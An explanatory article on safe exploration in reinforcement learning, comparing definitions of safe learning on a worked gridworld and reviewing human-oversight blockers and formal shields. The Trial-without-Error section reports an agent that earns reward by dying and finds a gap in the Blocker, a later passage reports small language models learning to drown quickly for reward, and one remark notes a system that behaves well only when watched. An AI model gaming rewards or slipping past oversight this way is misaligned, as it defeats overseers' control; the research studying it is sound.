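# What safe exploration should prevent: accidental mistakes or every avoidable cost of learning

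## Learning by trial and error, and the harm it can do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. The program has no correct answers to copy, so it can only discover which actions earn reward by also trying some that don't. In a computer game, a bad action loses a few points. In a factory or on a road, it can break things or injure people. Safe exploration is the research problem of limiting such harm while the program is still learning. Researchers disagree about what counts as harm. Some count only accidents that must never happen, some count any total harm above a set limit, and others count everything from mechanical wear to catastrophe.

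### Agent, reward and policy

The program that learns is the *agent*, and the world it interacts with is its *environment*. In their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, because the agent is only the part that makes decisions. This means that damage to the robot's body counts as damage to the agent's environment, as does damage to nearby furniture.

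At each step of the interaction, the agent has some information about the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over the long run, so an agent with a good policy will sometimes accept a low reward now to get higher ones later.

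Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot arm that learns to pick up parts and put them in place. Its actions are the voltages applied to its motors, its state consists of the latest angles and speeds of its joints, and it receives a reward of +1 for each part it places. If the arm works above a table and beside a worker, it can do many kinds of harm that this reward does not measure. It receives the same +1 whether it sets the part down gently or hits the worker's elbow on the way.

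Many tasks break into *episodes*, which are separate runs such as one game of chess or, for the arm, one tray of parts. After each episode, a reset returns the environment to a starting state, so the next episode doesn't depend on how the last one ended. In a simulator, episodes are fully independent because the reset also restores the broken table and the injured worker. On a factory floor, someone can return the arm to its starting position and bring a new tray, but the worker is still bruised.

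Engineers also separate *training*, when the algorithm keeps changing the policy in response to rewards, from *deployment*, when the finished policy is put to use. (The two overlap if a system keeps learning in use.) A policy that is faultless in deployment can still have done a great deal of damage during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announces a set of simulated test environments. The aim is algorithms that are safe during training as well, so that a self-driving car, for instance, could learn to avoid crashes without first having any.

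For a long time, RL agents did little real damage while learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, observed that engineers typically trained them mostly or entirely in simulation, and expected a shift towards real-world training because some settings, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent might learn about danger in a simulator and then explore more cautiously outside it, but that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

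### Why a learner takes harmful actions

*Exploration* means taking actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn from them. *Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best so far. An agent needs both, because if it only exploits, it may settle on mediocre behavior and never discover a better option.

The simplest way to mix exploration and exploitation is *ε-greedy* exploration. At each step the agent takes a random action with probability ε (epsilon, a small number such as 0.1), and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions to choose from and 1,000 steps to learn in. An agent that never explored earned about 1 unit of reward per step, out of a possible 1.55 or so. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems, because in the others its early tries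 of that action turned out badly and it never went back. The agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action, but never took it more than 91% of the time, because it exploits on only 90% of steps and picks the best action by chance on one in ten of the rest.

That ceiling is where the safety problem begins. At ε = 0.1, an episode of 1,000 steps holds about 100 random actions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robot arm has ten possible movements at every step and that one of the ten swings it into something. Suppose also that the arm has already learned this perfectly, and never makes the bad movement when it exploits. Each step then carries a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of a harmful random movement:

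harmful movements per episode ≈ 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

The chance that a whole episode passes without one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. More learning does not improve these odds, because the random draw does not depend on what the agent has learned.

A designer can lower ε, or let it shrink during training. With ε at 0.01, the same arm makes one harmful movement per episode instead of ten. But lowering ε also slows learning. In Sutton and Barto's test, the agent with the smaller ε improved more slowly, although it would eventually have overtaken the other.

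More sophisticated exploration is not necessarily safer either. Instead of exploring at random, a method called upper-confidence-bound selection favors actions the agent has tried less often, and it ranks untried actions first. On a ten-action problem, it tries every action once in the first ten steps. If one of those actions is hitting the worker, the agent will hit the worker within those ten steps. Amodei and colleagues criticize common exploration methods, including ε-greedy, for making no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They add that methods which follow one consistent exploration plan over a long period could do more harm than random ones, since carrying out a bad plan may be worse than making scattered bad moves.

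Even so, much of the harm in exploration is avoidable. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Whether a researcher has to avoid all such harm, or only some of it, is a separate question.

### Cost and regret

Two quantities recur in the literature. A *cost function* is a signal, separate from the reward, that records how unsafe a step was. The simplest version, and the default in Safety Gym, has only two values:

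cₜ = 1 if the agent does something unsafe at step t, and cₜ = 0 otherwise

For the robot arm, a designer might set the cost to 1 whenever the arm touches the worker or the table. The reward stays at +1 per part, and the costs add up separately.

*Regret* is the reward lost by learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average in one episode, π* for the best policy, and πₖ for the policy that the agent actually follows in episode k, random actions included. Over K episodes,

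Regret(K) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π*) − J(π₂)] + … + [J(π*) − J(πK)]

In the ten-action test, each step is effectively its own episode. Once it had settled, the agent that never explored earned about 1 unit of reward per step out of a possible 1.55, so it fell short by about 0.55 units per step, or roughly 550 over 1,000 steps.

Cost and regret can differ. If the only reward is +1 per part, an arm that bumps the worker but still places every part on time has zero regret, even though its cost rises with every bump. Regret measures harm only as far as the designer has written the harm into the reward. Conversely, an arm that moves very slowly to avoid hitting anyone has no cost but a large regret.

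### Exploring within an episode and across episodes

An agent can gather information for two different purposes. *Within-episode exploration* gathers information for use in the current episode. Suppose the parts on each tray differ in weight. The arm may lift the first part a centimetre and hold it there to judge its weight before swinging it across the table. This takes a moment but helps the arm with the same tray. Ordinary training reinforces the habit because a policy that includes it earns more reward per episode.

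*Across-episode exploration* gathers information to improve the policy in later episodes. Here the arm tries a fast, untested swing that will probably drop today's part, because the result may show how to work faster next week. Optimising only for reward in the current episode gives a policy no incentive to do this. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger points out in a forum post on safe exploration that designers have to encourage it explicitly, and that the resulting behaviour can conflict with the current episode's reward. The random actions in ε-greedy exploration are an example.

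Both kinds of exploration can cause harm. Even a careful test lift can drop a part on someone's foot. But they differ in who benefits. With across-episode exploration, the worker standing beside the arm today bears the risk, while the benefit comes in later episodes.

### Which harms should safe exploration prevent?

The robot arm can do three kinds of harm while it learns. It may strike a person. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that might flail at random at the start of training, because it does not yet know what to do, and hit someone working nearby. The arm may also crash into the table. Even without touching anything, it may move in ways that wear out its joints sooner than other movements would. Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, lists this wear alongside the crash into the table in a comment on Hubinger's post. Everyone would rather avoid all three harms, but people disagree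 about which of them safe exploration, as a research problem, should prevent.

What researchers measure depends on what they think safe exploration should prevent. Imagine three training runs of a robot arm that end with equally good policies. In the first, the arm struck a worker once and was otherwise gentle. In the second, it hurt nobody but hit the table forty times. In the third, it hit nothing but ruined its joints within a month. The first run is the worst by number of injuries. If each contact counts as one point, the second is far worse than the first, and the third has a perfect score. The third could be the worst if researchers compare repair bills. All three measures are reasonable, but they rank the runs differently.

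The kind of harm researchers want to prevent also determines which algorithms they build. To keep a robot from hitting someone, a factory can surround it with a barrier or install a switch that shuts it down when anyone comes too close, two measures that OpenAI mentions. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for a robot helicopter, a fixed rule that overrides the learned policy and makes the machine climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They do little to prevent wear on a robot's joints, because no single movement does the damage and so none should trigger the override. A small penalty at every step suits that kind of harm better. Sutton and Barto suggest one for their own robot arm, a slightly negative reward that depends on how jerky the motion is, although their purpose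 is smooth movement and not safety. A third option is an algorithm that needs fewer tries to learn, which would reduce both bumps and wear.

The choice of target also affects when training may continue. If the target is harm that must never happen, one blow to a worker is a failure, and the engineers should stop and redesign. If the target is to keep total harm below a limit, they can continue until the arm reaches that limit. If every harm counts according to its size, no particular event ends the training, and the engineers have to keep asking whether what the arm still has to learn is worth the harm that learning it will cause.

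Proposals differ on what safe exploration should prevent. The narrowest answer is accidental mistakes, meaning harmful outcomes that nobody intended, such as the blow to the worker. Hubinger objects that the meaning of "accident" depends on whose point of view is taken, and would define the problem as improving across-episode exploration. Ray and colleagues propose constrained RL, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit that the designer chooses. Aray expects a smooth range from accidents to other unwanted outcomes, with no sharp boundary, and places both joint wear and a crash into the table on it. Another commenter in the discussion under Hubinger's post would drop the separate target and ask only for low regret, arguing that where catastrophes are possible, a learner with low regret has to be safe. Others would target harm that the agent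 cannot undo, above all *traps*, which are states from which it can never again reach good outcomes.

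## How researchers have defined safe exploration

Most attempts to define safe exploration began with a machine that somebody could not afford to break, such as a gas turbine, a model helicopter or a rover. Researchers turned that worry into conditions that an algorithm can check, and the conditions forbid quite different things. A small grid makes the differences visible. A robot steps between neighbouring cells, and for now every move works as intended:

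```
start    rough    doorway  →  goal
ledge    wall     wall        wall
pit      wall     wall        wall
```

The robot earns 10 for entering the goal. It loses 1 for entering the rough cell, because the ground there wears its wheels, and 100 for entering the pit, which wrecks it. All other moves earn 0. The ledge is harmless in itself, but one more step down leads into the pit. The door to the goal opens one way only, so the robot cannot come back through it. The best plan is to cross the rough cell and go through the door, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9. The robot does not know any of this at first.

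### Unsafe states and a backup policy

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to explore an industrial plant without damaging it. They call a step *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold set by the designer, and an action fatal if it has any positive probability of causing such a step. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal step. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. Every other state is *safe*.

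In this grid, the designer separates damage from ordinary wear by choosing the number τ. With τ = −5, the only fatal move is the step from the ledge into the pit. The ledge is critical, but the robot may visit it as long as it steps back up. It may also cross the rough cell and go through the door. With τ = −0.5, crossing the rough cell is also fatal. That makes the start cell critical, and because Hans and colleagues require exploration to begin in a safe state, the robot could not begin.

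A good reward now does not mean that a state is safe. Hans and colleagues show this with a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, which has two variables, fuel and "humming", a vibration that can damage the turbine. At each step the agent can change the fuel by 0.05 at most. The humming then becomes 2 × fuel × humming, with a minimum of fuel/5, so above half fuel it tends to grow by itself. The reward is

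reward = 4 × fuel² − ((humming − fuel/5) / 5)²

and τ is −1. Take a turbine at fuel 0.95 and humming 3. A step that ends there earns about 3.3, far above the threshold. Suppose the agent now cuts the fuel as fast as it can. The humming still climbs to 5.4, then 9.2, then 14.7, and the rewards are 2.2, −0.4 and −5.9. The third step is fatal, and any other choice would have made the humming grow faster. The turbine was already lost while it was earning 3.3.

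To avoid such states, the agent needs a *backup policy* that leads it back to states known to be safe. Existing plants often have a basic controller that can serve as one. The agent also needs an estimate, for each action, of the lowest reward it would receive if it took that action and then handed control to the backup policy. It explores outwards from the start, trying only actions that this estimate indicates are safe. In two experiments it explored most of the safely reachable states without a fatal step. The policies learned from the resulting data averaged a reward of between 1.132 and 1.166 per step, against an optimum of 1.166. But the simulated turbine had no randomness, and the researchers left the test on a real plant for later.

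### Being able to return

Randomness makes it hard to ban every possible fatal step. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in most real systems there is always some tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the machine. They also object that Hans and colleagues judge safety from the best estimate of how the system behaves and ignore how uncertain that estimate is.

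Moldovan and Abbeel base their own definition on *ergodicity*. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, so it can eventually recover from every mistake. Most exploration algorithms have guarantees that hold only in ergodic environments, and an environment where a helicopter can crash is not ergodic. A novice pilot copes by hovering low enough that switching off the engine would bring the helicopter down safely, and a careful skier stays out of valleys that have no lift.

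The formal version asks whether the agent could get home if someone ended the experiment at an arbitrary moment. An exploration policy πₒ is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

E_β E_{s₀,πₒ} [ E_{S_T,πᵣ} [ B_{s₀} ] ] ≥ δ

In this expression, B_{s₀} equals 1 if the agent returns to its home state s₀ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of getting home. The agent starts at s₀ and explores with πₒ until a random recall time T, then switches to πᵣ from whatever state S_T it has reached. The outermost average, over β, covers all the ways the world might work, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it. The user chooses the safety level, δ. At δ = 0.99, a helicopter would land safely at least 99 times in 100 when its operator called it back.

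Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to show why simpler definitions fail. Labelling some states unsafe does not work because a safe policy and an unsafe one can take the same action in the same state. Whether a policy is safe also depends on how often it takes that action and what it does next. Requiring only that a way home exists is not enough either. If two maps are equally likely, and the way home leads up in one and left in the other, the agent is certain that a route exists but does not know which to take. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works across the agent's whole belief. Planning with the average of the possible maps fails too, because a policy can look safe on the average map and be unsafe in the real world.

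Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that can be checked quickly. Their planner uses its average model but deducts a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. It first finds the best way home from each state, then the most informative exploration that still lets the agent return. The resulting policy always meets the original condition, but the agent may explore less than that condition allows.

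An earlier workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel, also called *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, demonstrates the idea on simulated terrain. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. A standard exploration algorithm called R-max, which favors unseen ground, gets trapped at the bottom. The safe explorer reveals the whole area it can explore and still return from. It needs a known way back, even if it can't retrace its last step.

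The return condition treats the grid differently from a reward threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance of recall before each move. A robot that heads straight for the goal goes through the door on its third move, so the chance that the recall comes in time is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081, or about 27%. A robot that heads straight for the pit falls in on its second move, so the chance is 19%. Both plans fail at a safety level of 0.8 because the robot has no chance of getting home after its last move. The condition does not distinguish a robot at the goal from one wrecked in the pit.

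The main objection to defining safety as reversibility is that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. In the workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent can reach its objective and then return to the start, and they expect this to hold in most interesting real problems. But a robot arm whose job is to weld parts together cannot unweld them. A designer could declare the goal an acceptable place to end up, but would then have to list the good irreversible outcomes in advance, and part of the appeal of the return condition is that it seems to need no such list.

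The return condition also permits some harm. The robot can still get home after crossing the rough cell, so it may cross the cell any number of times. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore combines a return condition with a separate safety constraint, and compares the combination with each part alone for a simulated rover near a crater. With only the safety constraint, the rover soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. With only the return condition, it concluded that it could get back from everywhere, so the condition excluded nothing. With both, it explored over 80% of the area it could reach safely. In the grid, both parts of the combination forbid the pit, and the return condition still forbids the door.

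### Reasonable performance, bad luck and a floor under the return

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected return (total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less) in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The requirement may apply during learning, during deployment or both. Because of the "and/or", reasonable performance is enough on its own. The definition therefore covers a program that loses too much money while learning to manage investments, even if it causes no physical harm. García and Fernández note that risk in this literature need not be physical, and they list company bankruptcies alongside helicopter crashes as examples of states to avoid.

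Much of the work that García and Fernández survey equates risk with bad luck. Even the policy with the best average return will sometimes do badly, and a cautious designer may prefer one with a slightly lower average and fewer disasters. The *worst-case* criterion goes furthest, ranking policies only by the lowest return they could produce. The survey reproduces an example that Heger published in 1994. If we leave out a small term that both policies share, one policy earns 311 on average but could earn as little as 44, while the other always earns 310. Ordinary RL picks the first because its average is one point higher, while the worst-case criterion picks the second, a choice few people would dispute.

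The same criterion can also stop a learner from acting at all. Suppose that in the grid, crossing the rough cell carries a one-in-a-million chance of breaking an axle, with a penalty of 100. The plan of going to the goal is still worth about 9 on average, but its worst case is now a broken axle, so a robot following the criterion stays at the start forever. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested a worst-case learning algorithm beside a simulated cliff, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a remedy, which is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level.

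A milder approach is to penalise the *variance* of the return, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average. The agent then maximises

E[R] − β × Var[R]

where R is the return and a larger β makes the agent more cautious. Variance is a poor measure of danger, though, because it counts pleasant surprises as much as unpleasant ones and gives little weight to rare disasters. In the version of the grid with the fragile axle, the variance of the plan is only about 0.012, so almost any limit would let the robot go ahead. In the original grid, every move has a certain result, so every fixed plan has a variance of zero, including the plan of walking straight into the pit. A limit on variance alone therefore forbids nothing at all there.

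Reasonable performance can also be a separate requirement. In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel suggest a floor under expected reward for systems that must stay in production while they learn, such as a chemical plant that experiments with its settings to cut costs but has to keep earning enough to cover its expenses. If the floor in the grid is 0 per episode, the robot may cross the rough cell if it goes on to the goal, for a total reward of 9, but not if it turns back, for −1. A robot that has not yet found the goal cannot tell which of these trips it is on, which makes the floor awkward to apply. Moldovan and Abbeel say the floor makes most sense when the operators already have a reasonably good policy and want to improve it.

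The strictest floor rises as the agent improves, so that expected return never falls during learning. Once the robot has a plan worth 9, every later episode must be worth at least 9. The robot may still visit the ledge on its way, since that doesn't lower the total, but it may not cross the rough cell a second time to look around, since that would lower the total to 8.

Any minimum on total reward allows harm that is offset by reward earned elsewhere. A robot arm that bruises a worker can stay above the minimum by placing a few extra parts. García and Fernández make a related criticism of constraints on return and its variance, saying that these do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also point out that the right threshold is hard to choose.

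They also observe that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, so the helicopter would have to crash first. They conclude that in a high-risk environment, no learner can avoid all such states without some outside knowledge, such as a teacher's demonstrations or advice. This limit applies to every definition here, however strict.

### Accidents, and harm weighed against what it teaches

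Unlike the conditions so far, Amodei and colleagues' description of an accident refers to what the designer intended. They describe an accident as a situation in which a human designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They list safe exploration as one of five accident problems and place it among those where the designer has specified the right objective but the agent acts badly because its information or model is poor.

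This makes their category narrower than it first appears. In their example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens, which is a failure of exploration. If the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its reward ignores vases, they call that a negative side effect. On their account, breaking the vase is a failure of exploration only if a better-informed robot with the same objective would have left it alone.

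Amodei and colleagues give examples of harm that range from a lost score in an Atari game to a crashed helicopter, an agent stuck in states it cannot leave, and serious problems in industrial control systems. They aim to prevent consequences "that outweigh the long-term value of exploration", so by this standard some harm is acceptable if the agent learns enough from it.

The comparison and the definition of an accident can give different results. Engineers who expect to lose three cheap drones while teaching a fourth to fly will hardly consider those losses accidents, though the losses might still outweigh what the engineers learn. In the grid, crossing the rough cell carries a penalty of 1 and opens the way to a reward of 10, so it easily passes the comparison. Falling into the pit carries a penalty of 100 and fails for a single robot, but it could pass if the wreck taught a thousand other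 robots where the pit was. Amodei and colleagues give no rule for the weighing, and the methods they list use firmer boundaries, such as staying where actions are reversible or keeping the chance of a huge negative reward small.

### A constraint that holds from the first step

The remaining approach keeps safety out of the reward. The designer writes a *side constraint*, a condition the agent must satisfy even if breaking it would earn more reward. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) considers robots and data-centre cooling, where critical constraints "must never be violated". Other versions can allow some violations. *A Survey on Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) defines the problem with a limit on the number of unsafe trials, often zero, and the constrained RL of Ray and colleagues limits expected cost.

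*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the strict version into a test. In one of its small grid environments, a robot on an island has to reach a goal without touching the water, which would break it and end the episode. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. It also receives its distance from the nearest water, counted in cells, and must keep that distance above zero even during learning.

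The second signal matters because it gives a warning that the reward does not. In the small grid, the reward is 0 both at the start and on the ledge. A signal for distance from the pit would fall from 2 at the start to 1 on the ledge, so the robot could learn to stop there without ever falling in. The constraint would forbid only the step into the pit. Leike and colleagues do not reserve such constraints for disasters. One of their examples for a robot arm is a limit on the torque (twisting force) at its joints, which covers mechanical strain that a narrower definition would leave out.

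Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither could use the distance signal. Their finished policies solved the task, but each algorithm had violated the constraint as written the first time it stepped into the water.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the gridworlds with language models, giving them the map as text without explaining the goal or the dangers. In the island gridworld, four models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family did almost perfectly without any training on the task, averaging between 43.7 and 46.0 points against an estimated maximum of about 45. These models already had a good deal of knowledge about maps and water, which is the outside knowledge that García and Fernández say a learner needs.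 The result is therefore little evidence of whether an agent can learn safely by trial and error.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on the island with RL, with much worse results. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They treated the water as the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. Each step also lost a point, so ending the episode quickly in the water scored better than walking a long way without reaching the goal, and training reinforced the mistake. With 14 billion parameters, one of three training runs came close to the maximum score by walking to the goal, but the other two did not do so reliably.

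For this task the researchers reported only reward, because they said reward and safety coincide there. They did not report how often the models entered the water during training, which is what the original constraint is about. Reward is also a doubtful measure of safety here, since they themselves found that drowning quickly can earn more reward than a long walk.

The table compares the definitions on the original grid, where every move works as intended. For the return condition, the robot takes the shortest route and has a 10% chance of being recalled before each move.

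| Definition | Where it draws the line | What it forbids in the grid | Does it tolerate harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states, Hans and colleagues | A reward below τ, here −5 | Ledge to pit | Yes, if each step's reward stays at or above τ; otherwise not even a small chance |
| Ability to return, Moldovan and Abbeel | A chance of getting home below δ, here 0.8 | Going straight to the pit or through the door | Yes, if the way home stays open; also some chance of never returning |
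| Worst outcome | Any policy whose lowest possible return is not the best available | Ledge to pit | Yes, if every alternative has a worse minimum |
| Limit on variance | Returns that scatter too widely | Nothing | Yes, if the harm is predictable |
| Floor under the return | Expected return below a set level, here 0 | Ledge to pit; crossing the rough cell and turning back | Yes, if rewards make up for it |
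| Return that never falls | Expected return below that of the current policy, here 9 | Ledge to pit; a second crossing of the rough cell | Yes, if the total does not drop |
| Side constraint, Leike and colleagues | Distance from the danger reaching zero, even once | Ledge to pit | Not the harm it names; all other harm passes |
| Harm weighed against learning, Amodei and colleagues | Harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring | Ledge to pit, unless the lesson is worth more than the robot | Yes |

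## The case for aiming only at accidental mistakes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a limited defense of the narrowest target in comments on two forum posts by Hubinger, in 2019 and 2020.

The 2019 post dealt with exploration that a policy learns, rather than random actions that a designer adds. Shah replied that in machine learning, safe exploration usually means that "the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident". By that standard, ε-greedy exploration is unsafe, because a random action can land the agent in a trap. To Shah, Hubinger seemed to be asking whether an exploring agent is trying to deceive or hurt people. Shah thought the two problems were almost unrelated and objected to calling both safe exploration. Hubinger agreed that his concern was not about accidental mistakes, and said he had no strong feelings about the name.

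In his 2020 post, Hubinger at first said Shah considered this the best definition. Shah answered that he had only reported the current definition and had argued against giving an established term a second meaning. Hubinger then changed "best" to "current". Shah added that he, too, doubted the definition made sense for powerful AI systems, because it is framed from the viewpoint of an engineer outside the whole system. He thought it made a lot of sense for the machine learning of the day. His example was training a self-driving car without a single collision, which engineers can achieve by using their own knowledge to guide the training.

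### The argument in four premises

A fuller case for the narrow target runs as follows:

1. Machine-learning researchers already use "safe exploration" for learning without accidental mistakes.
2. An agent that errs and an agent that explores in order to deceive or harm people pose separate problems.
3. Engineers can name the mistakes in advance.
4. A person or a program can block a named mistake, or prove that it cannot happen.

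Shah states the premises about usage and about separate problems, and his point about terminology needs only these two. He comes close to stating the other two when he says that engineers' knowledge can guide training. The technical papers he cites, and later research in the same line, rely on them. The argument that researchers should *aim* only at accidents depends on all four.

Shah's report of the usage is mostly right. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) describe the problem as balancing exploration against the need to avoid catastrophic failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) also want to keep a half-trained agent out of catastrophically unsafe regions, though they only put an upper bound on the likelihood of failure. But García and Fernández define the field more broadly,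 so Shah is right to say only "usually".

Accidental mistakes can plausibly be treated as a separate problem because they have a different remedy. If a robot arm crushes a glass part because it has never handled glass, more experience with glass will help. But if a system behaves gently only while engineers are watching, more experience may just teach it to tell when they are watching.

### A person who blocks the agent's actions

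In *Trial without Error* (2017), which Shah cites, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether human intervention could reduce accidents to zero. They call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

Before each action the agent proposes reaches the environment, the overseer either allows it or substitutes a safe one, in which case the agent receives a penalty. The system records each proposal and whether the overseer blocked it. After a few hours, the researchers use these records to train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then permanently replaces the overseer.

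Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. These games have no real catastrophes, so they defined one for each. In *Pong*, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it must not lose a life on the first level. They chose only catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment, so that the overseer would not need to be good at the game. Two of the researchers served as overseers, for about four and a half hours per game.

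Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, it reduced deaths from about 5,000 to about 100 per million frames.

The researchers also tested penalties alone, taking away a large amount of reward for each catastrophe but never blocking the agent's actions. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In *Pong* the reason appears to be *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off learning, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 per episode to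 0.003, and to zero once they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices. The blocker therefore needs to stay on for as long as the agent keeps learning.

In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where the agent scores more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top edge of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote, a position the Blocker apparently did not recognise as dangerous. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

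These deaths are hard to classify as accidental mistakes. The researchers did not intend them, but the agent earned more reward by dying, and training strengthened the habit. Hubinger starts from cases like these in doubting that "accident" has a single meaning. They also make it harder to distinguish an agent that errs from one that works against its overseers. In *Pong*, the Blocker stopped even an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A good enough blocker works regardless of why the agent chose an action, but an agent that gains reward from the forbidden outcome will find the blocker's gaps sooner than one that makes random mistakes.

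### The hours of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of oversight with a simple product:

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In *Pong*, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). A fresh agent tried the move often, but once it had learned to avoid it, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 observations. Had the agent been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. So a safer agent takes longer to oversee, at least when the purpose is to train a replacement for the overseer.

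Something similar happened in *Space Invaders*. After the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed at the far left of the screen and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right instead. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has dangerous ledges scattered over many rooms, they estimated that it would take at least a year of watching. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

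More recent robot-learning systems with human intervention still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second learned agent, with human takeover as a backup. That saves labour, but the second agent can also make mistakes, as the Blocker did.

### Shields built from a formal rule

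Shah also cites a method that needs no overseer during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), engineers write the safety requirement in a formal language, and a program uses it to compute a *shield*. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step or checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Their simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The agent controls the valve and has to learn how to save energy. Meanwhile the tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later", the rules on the water level and on closing the valve are

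G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

A matching rule covers opening. The engineers also supply a rough model of the tank, which here consists of the ranges for the flows. The program treats the problem as a game in which the agent sets the valve and an opponent chooses the worst flows that the model allows. It finds the set W of situations from which the agent can obey the rules forever. In each situation, the shield then allows

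{actions after which the situation stays in W, whatever the opponent does}

Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. The tank wouldn't overflow in the next second, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds. If nobody drew any water in that time, up to 6 litres would flow in and fill the tank to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank. The agent doesn't have to overflow the tank to learn these limits.

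Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and that it blocks an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation. They tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster, partly because a single blocked proposal could teach the agent about several actions. However, a shield that corrects actions after the agent has chosen them has to stay in place after training, because the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

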